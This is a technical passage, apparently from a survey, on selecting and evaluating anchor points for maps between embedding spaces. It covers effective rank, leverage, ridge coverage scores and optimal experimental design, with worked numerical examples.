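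Moschella and colleagues compared rules for selecting the anchors in relative representations. They used 300 anchor words and about 20,000 English words with vectors from two older models, FastText and Word2Vec. One score was the overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in the two sets of relative representations, where 1 is complete agreement.

From FastText to Word2Vec, the overlap was 0.34 with random anchors, 0.34 with farthest-point anchors and 0.35 with k-means anchors. In the other direction it was 0.39, 0.41 and 0.39. The paper says farthest-point selection was best everywhere on this score, but k-means was slightly ahead from FastText to Word2Vec. Farthest-point anchors also gave the lowest average cosine similarity between a word's two representations, 0.81 and 0.83 in the two directions, compared with 0.86 for random anchors.

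The choice of anchors mattered more in two other cases. Drawing them from only about a thousand of the most frequent words lowered the overlap to 0.27 and 0.35, which is some evidence that anchors from a narrow part of the pool do worse. With 500 anchor images from CIFAR-10 and two image models, the average reciprocal rank of the correct match was 0.37 and 0.39 for farthest-point anchors, 0.27 and 0.30 for random ones, and 0.25 and 0.27 for k-means.

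Later studies have often changed something else along with the anchors. Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, found that k-means anchors beat random ones in almost all tests of translation between image models. But each k-means anchor was the average of five images from a cluster, and averaging reduces noise whether or not it improves coverage.

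In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) trained anchors, each a weighted average of data points, to cover the data and avoid redundancy. They also replaced cosine similarity with a measure that adjusts for how widely the data spread in each direction. When they applied a sentiment classifier trained on German reviews to French ones, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, rose from 67 with random anchors and cosine similarity to 92 with both changes. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the anchors.

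The most direct evidence on fitted maps comes from Chivukula, Wang and Yoon (2026), in *ERA*, who varied the anchors while keeping the number of anchors and the fitting method fixed. Their maps were small neural networks that translated from Qwen-Embedding-3-0.6B, with 1,024 dimensions, to gemini-embedding-001, with 3,072. They chose documents as anchors either at random or by farthest-point selection with cosine similarity. The score measures how well a search with translated queries reproduces the target model's own top ten results, with 1 for perfect agreement. For their own fitting method, the scores were:

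| Collection | 100 anchors: farthest-point | 100: random | 400: farthest-point | 400: random | 1,000: farthest-point | 1,000: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.241 | 0.142 | 0.568 | 0.361 | 0.670 | 0.563 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.190 | 0.175 | 0.434 | 0.401 | 0.544 | 0.509 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 0.152 | 0.188 | 0.401 | 0.379 | 0.496 | 0.478 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.173 | 0.183 | 0.317 | 0.302 |
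| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 0.063 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 0.391 | 0.424 |

On ArguAna, 400 anchors chosen by farthest-point sampling did as well as 1,000 chosen at random. Chivukula and colleagues attribute such gains to redundancy. For example, if 900 of a corpus's 1,000 documents are near-duplicates, a random sample of 100 anchors would include about 90 near-duplicates and only about 10 of the other 100 documents.

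On SciDocs, which has isolated outliers, random anchors outperformed farthest-point selection at every budget. At 400 anchors the advantage was 0.048, larger than farthest-point selection's gain on SciFact or NFCorpus, though Chivukula and colleagues describe it as slight.

Chivukula and colleagues ran the same comparison with two other fitting methods. Across all 45 combinations of collection, method and budget, farthest-point anchors scored higher in 24, random anchors scored higher in 19, and two were ties. Random selection won 10 of 15 comparisons with 100 anchors, but only 3 of 15 with 1,000, probably because the first farthest-point picks are mostly outliers and the method reaches the dense regions only later. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance. They suggest choosing a point at some percentile of distance instead of the farthest one, but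 did not test this. They used 4,000 random anchors for their main results.

The metric and the space used to select anchors also limit what these comparisons show about coverage in the source space. Chivukula and colleagues selected anchors in the target space, where the document vectors already existed, so they only had to embed the chosen documents with the source model. Hüttebräucker and colleagues clustered in the source space. Yu and colleagues selected anchors in each model's space, combined the selections and drew a random subset. If the two spaces arrange their inputs differently, anchors that are well spread in one may leave gaps in the other.

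Even when the anchors cover the pool, a map may also work poorly on states of another kind. Chivukula and colleagues fitted their maps to documents but applied them to search queries, which tend to occupy a different part of an embedding space. On SciFact, a map fitted to 4,000 documents scored 0.676 for search quality, measured against human judgements of relevance. Further training on queries from the same collection raised this to 0.837, compared with 0.916 for the target model. Some of the improvement may come from having more training data. But adding the queries would not have changed a covering radius computed over the documents, unless a query lay closer to the most isolated document than its nearest anchor.

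## Effective rank: how many directions the anchors vary in

A linear map can predict poorly for a new state even when that state is close to an anchor, because least squares estimates the slope along a direction only from anchors that differ along it. The ordinary rank of the centred anchor matrix X counts every independent direction in which the anchors differ, however slightly. An effective rank gives less weight to directions in which they differ little, so it need not be a whole number.

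### Three formulas

Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of X. Their squares are proportional to the anchors' variances along the corresponding directions.

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, divide each singular value by the total and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The entropy −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ increases as the shares become more even. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, each nonzero share is 1/k, the entropy is ln k, and the effective rank is k. If the k nonzero values are unequal, the effective rank is less than k, but never below 1.

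The participation ratio starts from shares of the variance, qᵢ = σᵢ²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …):

participation ratio = 1/Σqᵢ² = (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴

Here the large shares dominate, because a direction with 1% of the variance adds only 0.0001 to the sum of the qᵢ².

The stable rank depends even more on the strongest direction:

stable rank = Σσᵢ²/σ₁²

The effective rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. It does not depend on how the remaining variance is split among the other directions.

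In the six-anchor example, the singular values are 2.83, 2.83 and 0.14. The ordinary rank is 3, but Roy and Vetterli's formula gives 2.21, and the participation ratio and stable rank are both 2.00. The anchors are only 0.2 apart along the third axis, so that axis adds very little to any of the three measures.

*Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, derives all three kinds of formula from one family of entropies. Del Giudice recommends the formula based on ordinary entropy for general use and the participation ratio as a cautious lower estimate, but rejects the formula equivalent to the stable rank as too insensitive. For example, the stable rank is 2 both for variances of 2, 1 and 1 and for variances of 2 and 2.

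The tutorial computes the entropy from shares of variance, whereas Roy and Vetterli's formula, when applied to X itself, uses shares of the singular values. In the six-anchor example, using variance shares lowers the effective rank from 2.21 to 2.02, so a reported effective rank is hard to interpret without knowing which shares were used. The participation ratio never exceeds the entropy measure computed from the same variances (*BenchScope*, 2026).

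### Centring, scaling and dominant directions

The next table shows how changes in the six anchors affect the three measures. The last row is a separate case with 101 directions, one of which has a singular value ten times as large as each of the others.

| Anchors | Ordinary rank | Entropy of singular values | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six anchors, centred | 3 | 2.21 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
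| Moved by 10 along the first axis, not centred | 3 | 1.44 | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Each axis scaled to equal variance | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| With 100 more anchors at (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) | 3 | 1.50 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 101 directions, one dominant | 101 | 89 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

If the anchors are not centred, their mean acts as an extra, very strong direction. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which uses these measures to study how varied language models' outputs are, therefore computes them from centred embeddings. The values it computed without centring were smaller because the mean direction dominated.

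Scaling the axes raises all three measures to 3 but adds no information. A least-squares map fitted to the scaled anchors makes the same predictions, with the same sensitivity to noise, because its slopes adjust to the new units. The effective rank therefore depends partly on a choice of units that doesn't change those predictions. Ridge predictions do depend on the units, so the effective rank for a ridge map should come from the same scaled vectors as the fit.

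A single dominant direction affects the three measures very differently. In the last row of the table, one direction has as much variance as the other 100 equally strong directions combined. The entropy measure is still 89, but the stable rank is only 2. Both values are correct, but someone who saw only the stable rank might conclude that the anchors vary in just two directions.

### What a low or high value supports

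A low effective rank is a warning that the anchors determine some slopes much less well than others. For the stable rank, the warning has a simple proof. If the anchors span D directions and the stable rank is s, the squared singular values other than the largest add up to (s − 1)σ₁². The smallest of them cannot exceed their average, so

condition number ≥ √((D − 1)/(s − 1))

If the anchors span 500 directions and have a stable rank of 3, the condition number is at least 16. It can be much higher than the formula's lower limit, which is 1.4 in the six-anchor example, where the condition number is 20.

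A low effective rank shows that some directions are weak relative to the strongest, but they may still be strong enough. Adding 100 anchors at (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) lowers Roy and Vetterli's measure from 2.21 to 1.50 but makes no prediction noisier. Leverage, the factor by which a prediction multiplies the variance of the anchor noise, falls from 1.29 to 0.03 at Q and from 50.2 to 50.0 at R. Ranking anchor sets by effective rank would favour the original six, even though the larger set contains all of them.

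The effective rank also does not depend on the noise level or on the number of anchors as such. Replacing every anchor with ten inputs at the same position, each with its own noise, would cut the variance from anchor noise to a tenth but leave the effective rank unchanged.

A high value doesn't guarantee coverage either. In a space of 1,001 dimensions, if 1,000 directions have equal nonzero singular values and the last has a singular value of zero, all three measures equal 1,000. The fitted map still predicts the anchors' mean target vector for a new state that lies along the missing direction.

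Small anchor sets also tend to have a low effective rank. With n anchors it cannot exceed n − 1, and chance makes some directions look stronger than others. Del Giudice warns that this bias can be severe when there are about as many variables as observations. For example, if a pool varied equally in 384 dimensions, 500 random anchors would have a participation ratio of only about 217.

Statistical corrections can estimate the effective rank of the whole pool. For a map that is already fitted, the uncorrected value is more relevant because the map depends on the anchors used to fit it. But comparing uncorrected values between anchor sets of different sizes can be misleading.

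Effective rank also differs from intrinsic dimension, which influences how many anchors are needed for a small covering radius. Anchors on a curve that bends through 50 dimensions have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have an effective rank close to 50. A linear map needs a slope for each of those 50 directions, so effective rank is the better guide for such a map.

### Why redundant anchors harm relative representations

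When fitting a least-squares map, a near-duplicate anchor at worst takes the place of a more useful one, and it still averages out a little noise. Near-duplicates do more harm in a relative representation, where each coordinate is the similarity to one anchor. Ten anchors that point in almost the same direction give ten almost identical coordinates, so that direction counts about ten times in any comparison between two lists of similarities.

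Kordes and Dorent (2026), in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, work out what happens when the anchors are a random sample of the data. Let A be the matrix whose rows are the anchors, scaled to length one, so that the list of similarities for x is Ax. The dot product of two lists is then

(Ax)·(Ax′) = xᵀAᵀAx′

With many random anchors, AᵀA is close to n times the data's matrix of average squares and products. The list therefore stretches the data by a factor of about √(n·sᵢ) along a principal direction with average square sᵢ, which changes the average square to about n·sᵢ². This squares the ratio between the average squares of any two principal directions, so a ratio of 10 becomes 100. In the case with 101 directions, squaring the variances lowers the participation ratio from 4.0 to 1.02.

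Kordes and Dorent counteract this by changing the similarity between x and an anchor a to

xᵀM^(−γ/2)a, where M = AᵀA/n

With many anchors, the average square along each direction is then proportional to sᵢ^(2−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary cosine similarity. Setting γ = 1 makes the anchor matrix orthonormal, which exactly restores the original dot products between inputs if the anchors span the whole space. Setting γ = 2 gives whitening, which makes all directions equally strong.

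In theory the participation ratio rises steadily with γ, and it did with 2,000 or 4,000 anchor pairs of photographs and captions. With 500 pairs in about 384 dimensions, it peaked near γ = 1.5 and then dropped sharply. Whitening magnifies the weakest directions most, and these are the hardest to estimate from 500 anchors. Kordes and Dorent, whose method is for 100 to 500 pairs, therefore keep γ between 0 and 1. They choose the value at which the method best matches held-out anchors. In one run this was 0.75 for two collections of captioned photographs and 1.00 for a collection of molecules with descriptions.

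No value of γ can recover a direction that the anchors miss entirely. With 100 anchors in 384 dimensions, there are at least 284 such directions, and the lists of similarities contain no information about them.

With 500 pairs from one photograph collection, the full method ranked the right caption first for 36.6% of test photographs. Training the same small networks on the anchors alone achieved 22.1%. The improvement comes from the unpaired photographs and captions that the full method also uses, so it does not measure the benefit of orthonormalising. Kordes and Dorent chose all the anchors at random and leave which inputs to pair for future work.

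### Pruning anchors before inversion

Redundancy also makes it hard to turn a list of similarities back into a vector. Two unit-length anchors 5 degrees apart in a plane determine a vector's position along their shared direction well, but its position at right angles to that direction depends on the small difference between the two similarities. An error of 0.01 in one similarity can move the reconstructed vector by about 0.11, compared with 0.01 if the anchors were at right angles.

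Maiorca and colleagues start with as many random anchors as dimensions and prune them by farthest-point selection. They measure distance as one minus the absolute cosine similarity, so anchors that point in opposite directions also count as redundant. Selection stops once the remaining anchors are too close to those already chosen. Because pruning discards information, they repeat the selection from several random starts and average the reconstructed vectors.

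In tests with four language models on a question-classification task, the best results came with few anchors and a low condition number. The condition number and the number of anchors left after pruning correlated at 0.93. The correlation's positive sign follows from algebra, since removing an anchor can never raise the condition number when there are no more anchors than dimensions. A single anchor has the lowest possible condition number, 1. A low condition number therefore shows that the inversion is stable within the span of the remaining anchors, but not that those anchors cover the space.

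### Learned anchors and whitened similarity

Svendsen and colleagues train their averaged anchors with one penalty for leaving parts of the data far from any anchor and another for anchors that point in similar directions. Their similarity measure, the whitened inner product, is

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the embeddings. Any invertible affine change of the space leaves this value unchanged, which is not true of cosine similarity. In practice they blend Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix, with a weight of 15%, to make the inverse stable. This gives up some of the exact invariance.

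They typically estimate Σ from all the available embeddings, which don't have to be paired with embeddings in the other space. Kordes and Dorent estimate M from the anchors alone, which may be why full whitening was less stable for them.

The combined gains are large. When a classifier trained on another model's relative representations was applied to embeddings from the image network RexNet, its F1 score rose from 56.7 to 78.6. A classifier trained on RexNet's own vectors scored 81.6. In a test of matching sentences between the embedding spaces of four small language models, the right sentence came first in 82% to 96% of searches, compared with 0.3% to 10% for random anchors and cosine similarity.

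An ablation tested all four combinations of random or learned anchors with cosine or whitened similarity. Learned anchors made little difference with cosine similarity. With random anchors, whitened similarity matched inputs better than cosine similarity did, but often classified them less accurately. The largest gains in accuracy required both learned anchors and whitened similarity.

It does not isolate the effect of coverage, however, because a learned anchor also averages many data points, which reduces noise, and one version of the training rewards agreement between models. Svendsen and colleagues used effective rank to help choose their settings but did not report it as a result, so the experiments do not establish that a higher effective rank improves translation.

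### Equal effective rank, different directions

Effective rank describes only the anchors, which is its main limit. Roy and Vetterli prove that rotating all the vectors leaves their measure unchanged, and the same is true of the other two measures. Rotating the anchors away from a new state would therefore change none of these numbers.

In the six-anchor example, swapping the first and third axes puts two anchors at (0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0) and two at (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, −2). All three measures stay the same, but leverage rises from 1.3 to 450 at Q = (3, 0, 0) and falls from 50 to 0.3 at R = (0, 0, 1). A threshold on effective rank therefore cannot accept the original anchors for Q and reject the swapped ones.

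*Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (Desai and Narendra, 2026) compared effective rank with a measure that takes direction into account, but for synthetic training data rather than translation maps. Desai and Narendra took images without some feature, such as healthy chest X-rays, and made synthetic versions with the feature. For each pair, they subtracted the original's embedding from the synthetic version's and stacked the differences in a matrix.

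Discriminative span measures how well a combination of these differences can reproduce the direction that separates real images with the feature from real images without it. If the closest combination misses that direction by a fraction e of its length, the score is 1 − e. Desai and Narendra trained image classifiers on the synthetic data and correlated each measure with the best F1 score across five datasets.

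| Embedding model | Effective rank | Discriminative span |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.01 | 0.95 |
| DINOv2 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | −0.31 | 0.77 |

Effective rank was almost unrelated to F1 in two embedding spaces and had a moderate negative correlation with it (−0.31) in the third. With only five datasets, even that correlation is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. The number of image pairs also affects the comparison. The skin-lesion dataset had the fewest pairs (352) and the lowest effective rank in all three spaces, but one of the higher F1 scores.

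For the X-ray data, the measured rank depends heavily on the formula. Their difference matrix in the CLIP space had an effective rank of 246 by Roy and Vetterli's formula but a stable rank of only 3.1. Its condition number was about 94,000.

The high correlations for discriminative span depend heavily on the X-ray dataset, which had by far the lowest F1 score, 0.64, and the lowest span in every embedding space. Over the other four datasets, the correlations would be about 0.04 for CLIP, 0.87 for DINOv2 and −0.27 for ResNet-18.

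## Spectral coverage: whether the anchors determine the map where a new state lies

Unlike effective rank, spectral coverage depends on the new state or set of new states, as well as on the anchors.

Researchers have not settled on one formula for coverage. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed record of past decisions and must then judge a policy that leads to other situations. *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (2023) lists four competing coverage ratios from that field. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the field's theory, describes a further condition based on the direction in which the data vary least. For translation maps, the most important kinds of measure are leverage, ridge shrinkage and the ratio of variances.

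### Leverage

Leverage, h, is the sum of the squared weights kᵢ in a least-squares prediction, and so the factor by which the prediction multiplies the variance of the anchor noise. With x measured from the anchors' mean, each weight is 1/n plus an entry of xX⁺. Those entries add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish on squaring:

h(x) = 1/n + x(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵀ = 1/n + a₁²/σ₁² + a₂²/σ₂² + …

Here aᵢ is the coordinate of x along vᵢ. The term 1/n comes from noise in the anchors' mean target vector. The other terms come from noise in the slopes, and they are large when the new state has a large coordinate along a direction in which the anchors vary little.

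In the six-anchor example, where the σᵢ² are 8, 8 and 0.02, the leverage is 0.23 at P, 0.37 at S, 1.29 at Q and 50.2 at R. Anchor noise therefore adds about 39 times as much variance to the prediction at R as at Q. If the noise at each anchor has a standard deviation of 0.01, the resulting noise in the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.011 at Q and 0.071 at R.

The many target coordinates of a translation map all share the weights kᵢ, so one value of h applies to all of them. Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, predicted four measures of lake water quality jointly and had to combine four prediction variances into one number, for which they used the trace or the determinant of the prediction's covariance matrix. For a plain least-squares map, both rank the states exactly as h does.

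Leverage is also a distance in disguise. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, proves for the anchors themselves that

h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1)

where D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the anchors' mean in units of the anchors' standard deviation along each direction. The same algebra holds for new states. Q is 2.4 standard deviations from the mean and R is 15.8, although Q is three times as far away in ordinary distance. Because D starts from the mean and not from the nearest anchor, a state at the mean always has the lowest possible leverage, 1/n, even if there is no anchor anywhere near it.

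Because D accounts for correlations, leverage can flag an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary. *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles* (Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt, 2022) fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to ten variables, then used software to search for the highest prediction while keeping each variable within its observed range. The search ended at a patient with high LDL cholesterol and low total cholesterol, which is impossible because the total includes LDL. That point's leverage was 8.62, compared with a maximum of 0.18 among patients in the training data.

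The smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX, which is the basis of the condition in *A Tutorial*, gives a cruder guarantee. It treats all of x as if it lay in the anchors' weakest direction, so that

h(x) ≤ 1/n + ‖x‖²/σ_min²

At R this is exact. At S it gives 81 instead of 0.37, because S has no component along the weak third axis.

Leverage can be misleadingly low for states outside the anchors' span. When the anchors do not span the source space, XᵀX has no inverse, and software that substitutes the pseudo-inverse drops the missing directions from the sum. If the two anchors on the third axis move to the origin, the computed leverage at R falls from 50.2 to 0.17, lower than at P. This value correctly reflects the noise, since the map now predicts the anchors' mean target vector at R, and that average is not very noisy. But the prediction may be badly wrong, which the leverage does not measure. Whenever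 the anchors do not span the source space, the leverage must therefore be reported with the length of x(I − X⁺X), the part of the new state outside the span.

### Cook's rule

The statistician Dennis Cook proposed counting a new point as an extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the largest leverage among the data points. All six anchors in the example have leverage 0.67, so P and S pass this test, and Q and R fail.

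Every state in the convex hull of the anchors passes Cook's rule, so a state that fails must be outside the hull. This follows because leverage is a convex function of position, so its value at a weighted average of anchors is at most the weighted average of their leverages, and therefore at most the largest of them. However, some states outside the hull also pass. The point (1.3, 1.3, 0) passes with leverage 0.59, but it is outside the hull because no anchor's first two coordinates add up to more than 2. Bartley and colleagues word the rule as if passing proved that a state is in the hull, and so do Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015) in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*.

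The two tests give very different results in high dimensions. With 50,000 Gaussian anchors in 30 dimensions, at most about 6% of new states from the same distribution are inside the hull. Yet a new state has a higher leverage than every anchor only about once in 50,000 draws, because each point is equally likely to have the highest leverage. Cook's rule is therefore more useful for picking out unusual states, provided there are many more anchors than dimensions.

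The rule becomes too strict when there are fewer anchors per dimension. Sadeghi and Becker's map used 12,800 anchors in 4,096 dimensions. If those anchors were independent Gaussian draws, their leverages would average 0.32 and reach about 0.34. New states from the same distribution would average 0.47, so practically all of them would fail.

Anchors have lower leverage than new states because each anchor helps to determine the fit at its own position. The correction follows from a formula in Ding's chapter on leaving out one observation at a time, which gives an anchor with leverage h a leverage of h/(1 − h) relative to a fit on all the other anchors. An average of 0.32 becomes 0.47, which matches the new states. In the six-anchor example, the corrected threshold is 2 instead of 0.67. Q now passes because it is less exposed to noise than any anchor would be if that anchor were left out of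 the fit. R still fails by a wide margin.

Ash and colleagues also mention a cut-off of two or three times the average leverage. The average is (d + 1)/n when the anchors span the space, so this cut-off can be calculated without finding the maximum leverage. Twice the average is 1.33 in the example, and Q passes narrowly.

None of these thresholds works when there are fewer anchors than dimensions, because least squares can normally reproduce every anchor exactly. Every anchor's leverage is then 1, and the leave-one-out value is infinite. For data with more variables than observations, Ash and colleagues blend the covariance matrix with a diagonal matrix of the variables' variances. The blend always has an inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance can be computed. They set the threshold at three standard deviations above the mean distance of the training points. The method is deliberately lenient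 when data are scarce, and in simulations with 100 variables and far fewer observations it missed many of the extrapolated points.

Conn and colleagues extended Cook's rule to other kinds of regression by comparing prediction variances directly. They tested it on 100 simulated landscapes, in which a model estimated the number of animals everywhere from counts at 45 places. Keeping only the estimates for places that passed the rule substantially reduced bias, most of all when the surveyed places were bunched together. In one such landscape, which they chose to illustrate the problem, the model overestimated the total by 57% over the whole area and by 16% over the part that passed. This is decent evidence for the rule in models with a few explanatory variables, but weaker evidence for it in a space with thousands of dimensions.

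### Ridge shrinkage and the coverage score

Ridge avoids noisy slopes along weak directions by shrinking them. If the true relation is affine with slope matrix A, the average ridge slope over the noise is S_λA, where

S_λ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

This matrix multiplies the component of a state along vᵢ by σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ). The fraction is close to 1 when σᵢ² is much larger than λ and close to 0 when σᵢ² is much smaller. In the six-anchor example with λ = 0.1, the map keeps 8/8.1, or 99%, of any displacement along the first two axes, and 0.02/0.12, or 17%, along the third.

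Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score. For a vector δ in the source space, the score is

c = ‖δS_λ‖/‖δ‖

which is the share of the vector's length that survives the shrinkage. Their δ, the difference between two groups' mean source vectors, serves as a tool for steering or reading a model. For a single new state, the natural choice of δ is x itself, measured from the anchors' mean. The score is then 0.99 for P, Q and S and 0.17 for R.

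The score takes little extra computation because it uses the same decomposition as the fit. It requires no target vectors for the new states, and it depends on the anchors' target vectors only through the choice of λ.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a high score limits the error in the direction of a mapped tool. The proof keeps their assumptions of a linear relation and independent noise that averages to zero, both for the anchors and for the prompts that define the tool. The true counterpart of δ in the target space is then δA, and the map gives δS_λA on average. The proof has four steps:

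1. Along each vᵢ the map keeps a fraction f of δ and loses 1 − f. Since f² + (1 − f)² is never above 1, the squared lengths of the kept part and the lost part add up to at most ‖δ‖².
2. The kept part has length c‖δ‖, so the lost part has length at most ‖δ‖√(1 − c²).
3. The matrix A stretches any vector by at most its largest singular value, ‖A‖. The error in the target space is therefore at most ‖A‖‖δ‖√(1 − c²).
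4. The sine of the angle θ between the true vector and the mapped one is at most the length of the error divided by the length of the true vector, ‖δA‖.

Together these give

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖/‖δA‖

The factor κ is at least 1, and it is large when the true relation shrinks δ much more than it shrinks other vectors. It is unknown in advance because it depends on A. A score of 0.95 limits the angle to 18 degrees if κ = 1, but gives no limit if κ is above 3.2.

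The bound is also looser than it needs to be. At P, Q and S the map loses about 1.2% of the vector's length, but step 2 allows for a loss of up to 16%. The lost part, δ(I − S_λ), is as easy to compute as the kept part, and multiplying its length by ‖A‖ gives a tighter bound on the error. Reporting the length of the lost part beside the score would take little extra computation.

Bounding the angle makes sense for a steering direction, which the user will rescale anyway, but a translation map also has to get the length right. R lies exactly along one of the anchors' principal directions, so the ridge map shrinks its whole displacement by one factor. The average prediction therefore points in exactly the right direction from the mean but goes only a sixth of the way. That may be harmless for steering, but if the prediction is used as a target vector, it is off by 83% of the true displacement.

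The score also does not depend on a state's distance from the mean. Q is more than four times as far from the mean as P, but the two have equal scores because shrinkage removes the same fraction of each. The ridge bias at Q is therefore more than four times as large. The score does not show how the loss is distributed, either. With a score of 0.71, the map could keep 71% along every direction, or it could fully preserve the components that make up half of the squared length and lose the rest.

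The score's dependence on λ is a more serious problem. As λ falls towards zero, the score of every state in the anchors' span rises to 1. At R it is 0.17 for λ = 0.1, 0.67 for λ = 0.01 and 0.95 for λ = 0.001, although the anchors are the same. Lowering λ changes the expected error from bias to noise. At λ = 0.1, ridge cuts the factor on the noise variance at R from 50.2 to about 1.6 but introduces the 83% bias. If the true slope along the third axis is 1, this reduces the overall error only when the noise at each anchor has a standard deviation above about 0.12. Because a low score indicates bias and high leverage indicates noise, a coverage score from a lightly penalised map should be read together with the leverage. Armstrong and colleagues record a ridge version of leverage, x(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xᵀ, as a companion measure.

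They also show that new anchors can only help, in a limited sense. For a fixed λ and a fixed δ, adding an anchor never increases

u = λδ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹δᵀ

and the error is at most ‖A‖√u. In practice the user chooses λ afresh for each set of anchors, and then the guarantee is only approximate. For a single state there is a further gap, because a new anchor also moves the mean from which x is measured.

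The assumption about noise is as doubtful as the one about linearity. If the target embeddings encode sarcasm and the source embeddings do not, sarcasm counts as noise. On a batch of sarcastic reviews, this noise no longer averages to zero, and the mapped vectors are all off in the same direction. A score computed from the source vectors can still be close to 1, because those vectors contain no trace of sarcasm.

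### The largest variance ratio for a set of states

An engineer usually wants to know about a whole batch of new states. Let T be their matrix of average squares and products, with every state measured from the anchors' mean, and let Σ = XᵀX/n be the same matrix for the anchors. For any direction v, vᵀTv is the variance of the new states along v, counting any shift in their average, and vᵀΣv is the variance of the anchors. The measure is the largest ratio over all directions:

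C = max over v of vᵀTv/vᵀΣv

*Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) calls this the relative condition number. It equals the largest eigenvalue of Σ⁻¹T, and more anchors would help most along the corresponding eigenvector.

In the six-anchor example, the anchors' variances are 1.33, 1.33 and 0.0033. New states with variance 1 in every direction give ratios of 0.75, 0.75 and 300, so C is 300. If the new states did not vary along the third axis, C would be 0.75.

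Suppose the true relation is affine, and let E = W − A be the error in the fitted slopes. The average of ‖xE‖² over the new states is then at most C times its average over the anchors, whether the slope error comes from noise, ridge shrinkage or any other cause. This bound holds even when the new states and anchors don't overlap at all. If all the new states were at S, where there is no anchor, a comparison of densities would give an infinite ratio, but C is only 1.2. For a single state, C equals nh − 1, so it ranks individual states just as leverage does.

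As a guide to noise alone, the largest ratio is pessimistic. The average leverage over the new states is

1/n + (sum of the eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹T)/n

and it gives the average noise variance exactly. The sum of the eigenvalues lies between C and d times C. In the example it is 301.5, barely more than C, because one direction dominates. In a space of 4,096 dimensions in which all the ratios were equal, a bound built on C for each direction would be accurate, but if one direction had a high ratio and the rest had low ones, it could overstate the noise up to 4,096 times.

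Chance also inflates C, because C is a maximum over directions. For 12,800 Gaussian anchors in 4,096 dimensions and a batch of 3,200 new states from the same distribution, a standard result on random matrices gives a computed C of about 9, even though the two populations have equal variance in every direction. A fair reference value is the C of a held-out batch of the same size from the anchors' own source. With fewer anchors than dimensions, C is infinite for almost any real batch, and only a ridge version, which adds λ/n to the anchors' variance in every direction, remains usable.

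### Choosing anchors by optimal design

An engineer can choose anchors from the pool to keep leverage low. This is a problem in optimal design, the branch of statistics that deals with where to take measurements. A design assigns each input in the pool a share of the anchors. Let f = (1, x) be the source vector x with a 1 in front for the map's constant term, and let M be the average of fᵀf over the design. With n anchors in those proportions, the leverage at x is fM⁻¹fᵀ/n.

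A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which makes the region of plausible slopes as small as possible. A G-optimal design minimises the largest leverage in the pool. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the same designs achieve both goals, and that a design is optimal exactly when the largest leverage in the pool equals (d + 1)/n.

For the first half of the proof, *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2014) notes that the average of fM⁻¹fᵀ over the design is always the number of coefficients, here d + 1. The maximum therefore cannot be lower than d + 1. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) outlines the second half. When a small share of the design moves to a point x, the logarithm of the determinant changes at the rate nh(x) − (d + 1). If the determinant is already at its maximum, no such move can increase it, so nh(x) is at most d + 1 everywhere in the pool.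 Conversely, since the logarithm of the determinant is concave, a design that no small move improves maximizes the determinant.

With the theorem, the engineer can easily check optimality by computing the leverage of every input in the pool and comparing the largest with (d + 1)/n. The theorem also suggests an algorithm that repeatedly shifts weight to the input with the highest leverage, much as farthest-point selection repeatedly adds the input with the largest distance. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites a result that a method of this kind comes within a factor of two of the lowest possible maximum leverage, using a number of distinct points that grows only slightly faster than the dimension.

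The six anchors already form an optimal design over their own positions. Each has leverage 4/6, which equals (d + 1)/n, and no other way of placing six anchors at those points, with repeats allowed, gives a lower maximum leverage over them. This optimality does not limit the leverage at other points, and the leverage at R is 50.2. Replacing the anchor at (0, 0, 0.1) with R would reduce the leverage at R to 0.99 and raise it at Q only from 1.29 to 1.32.

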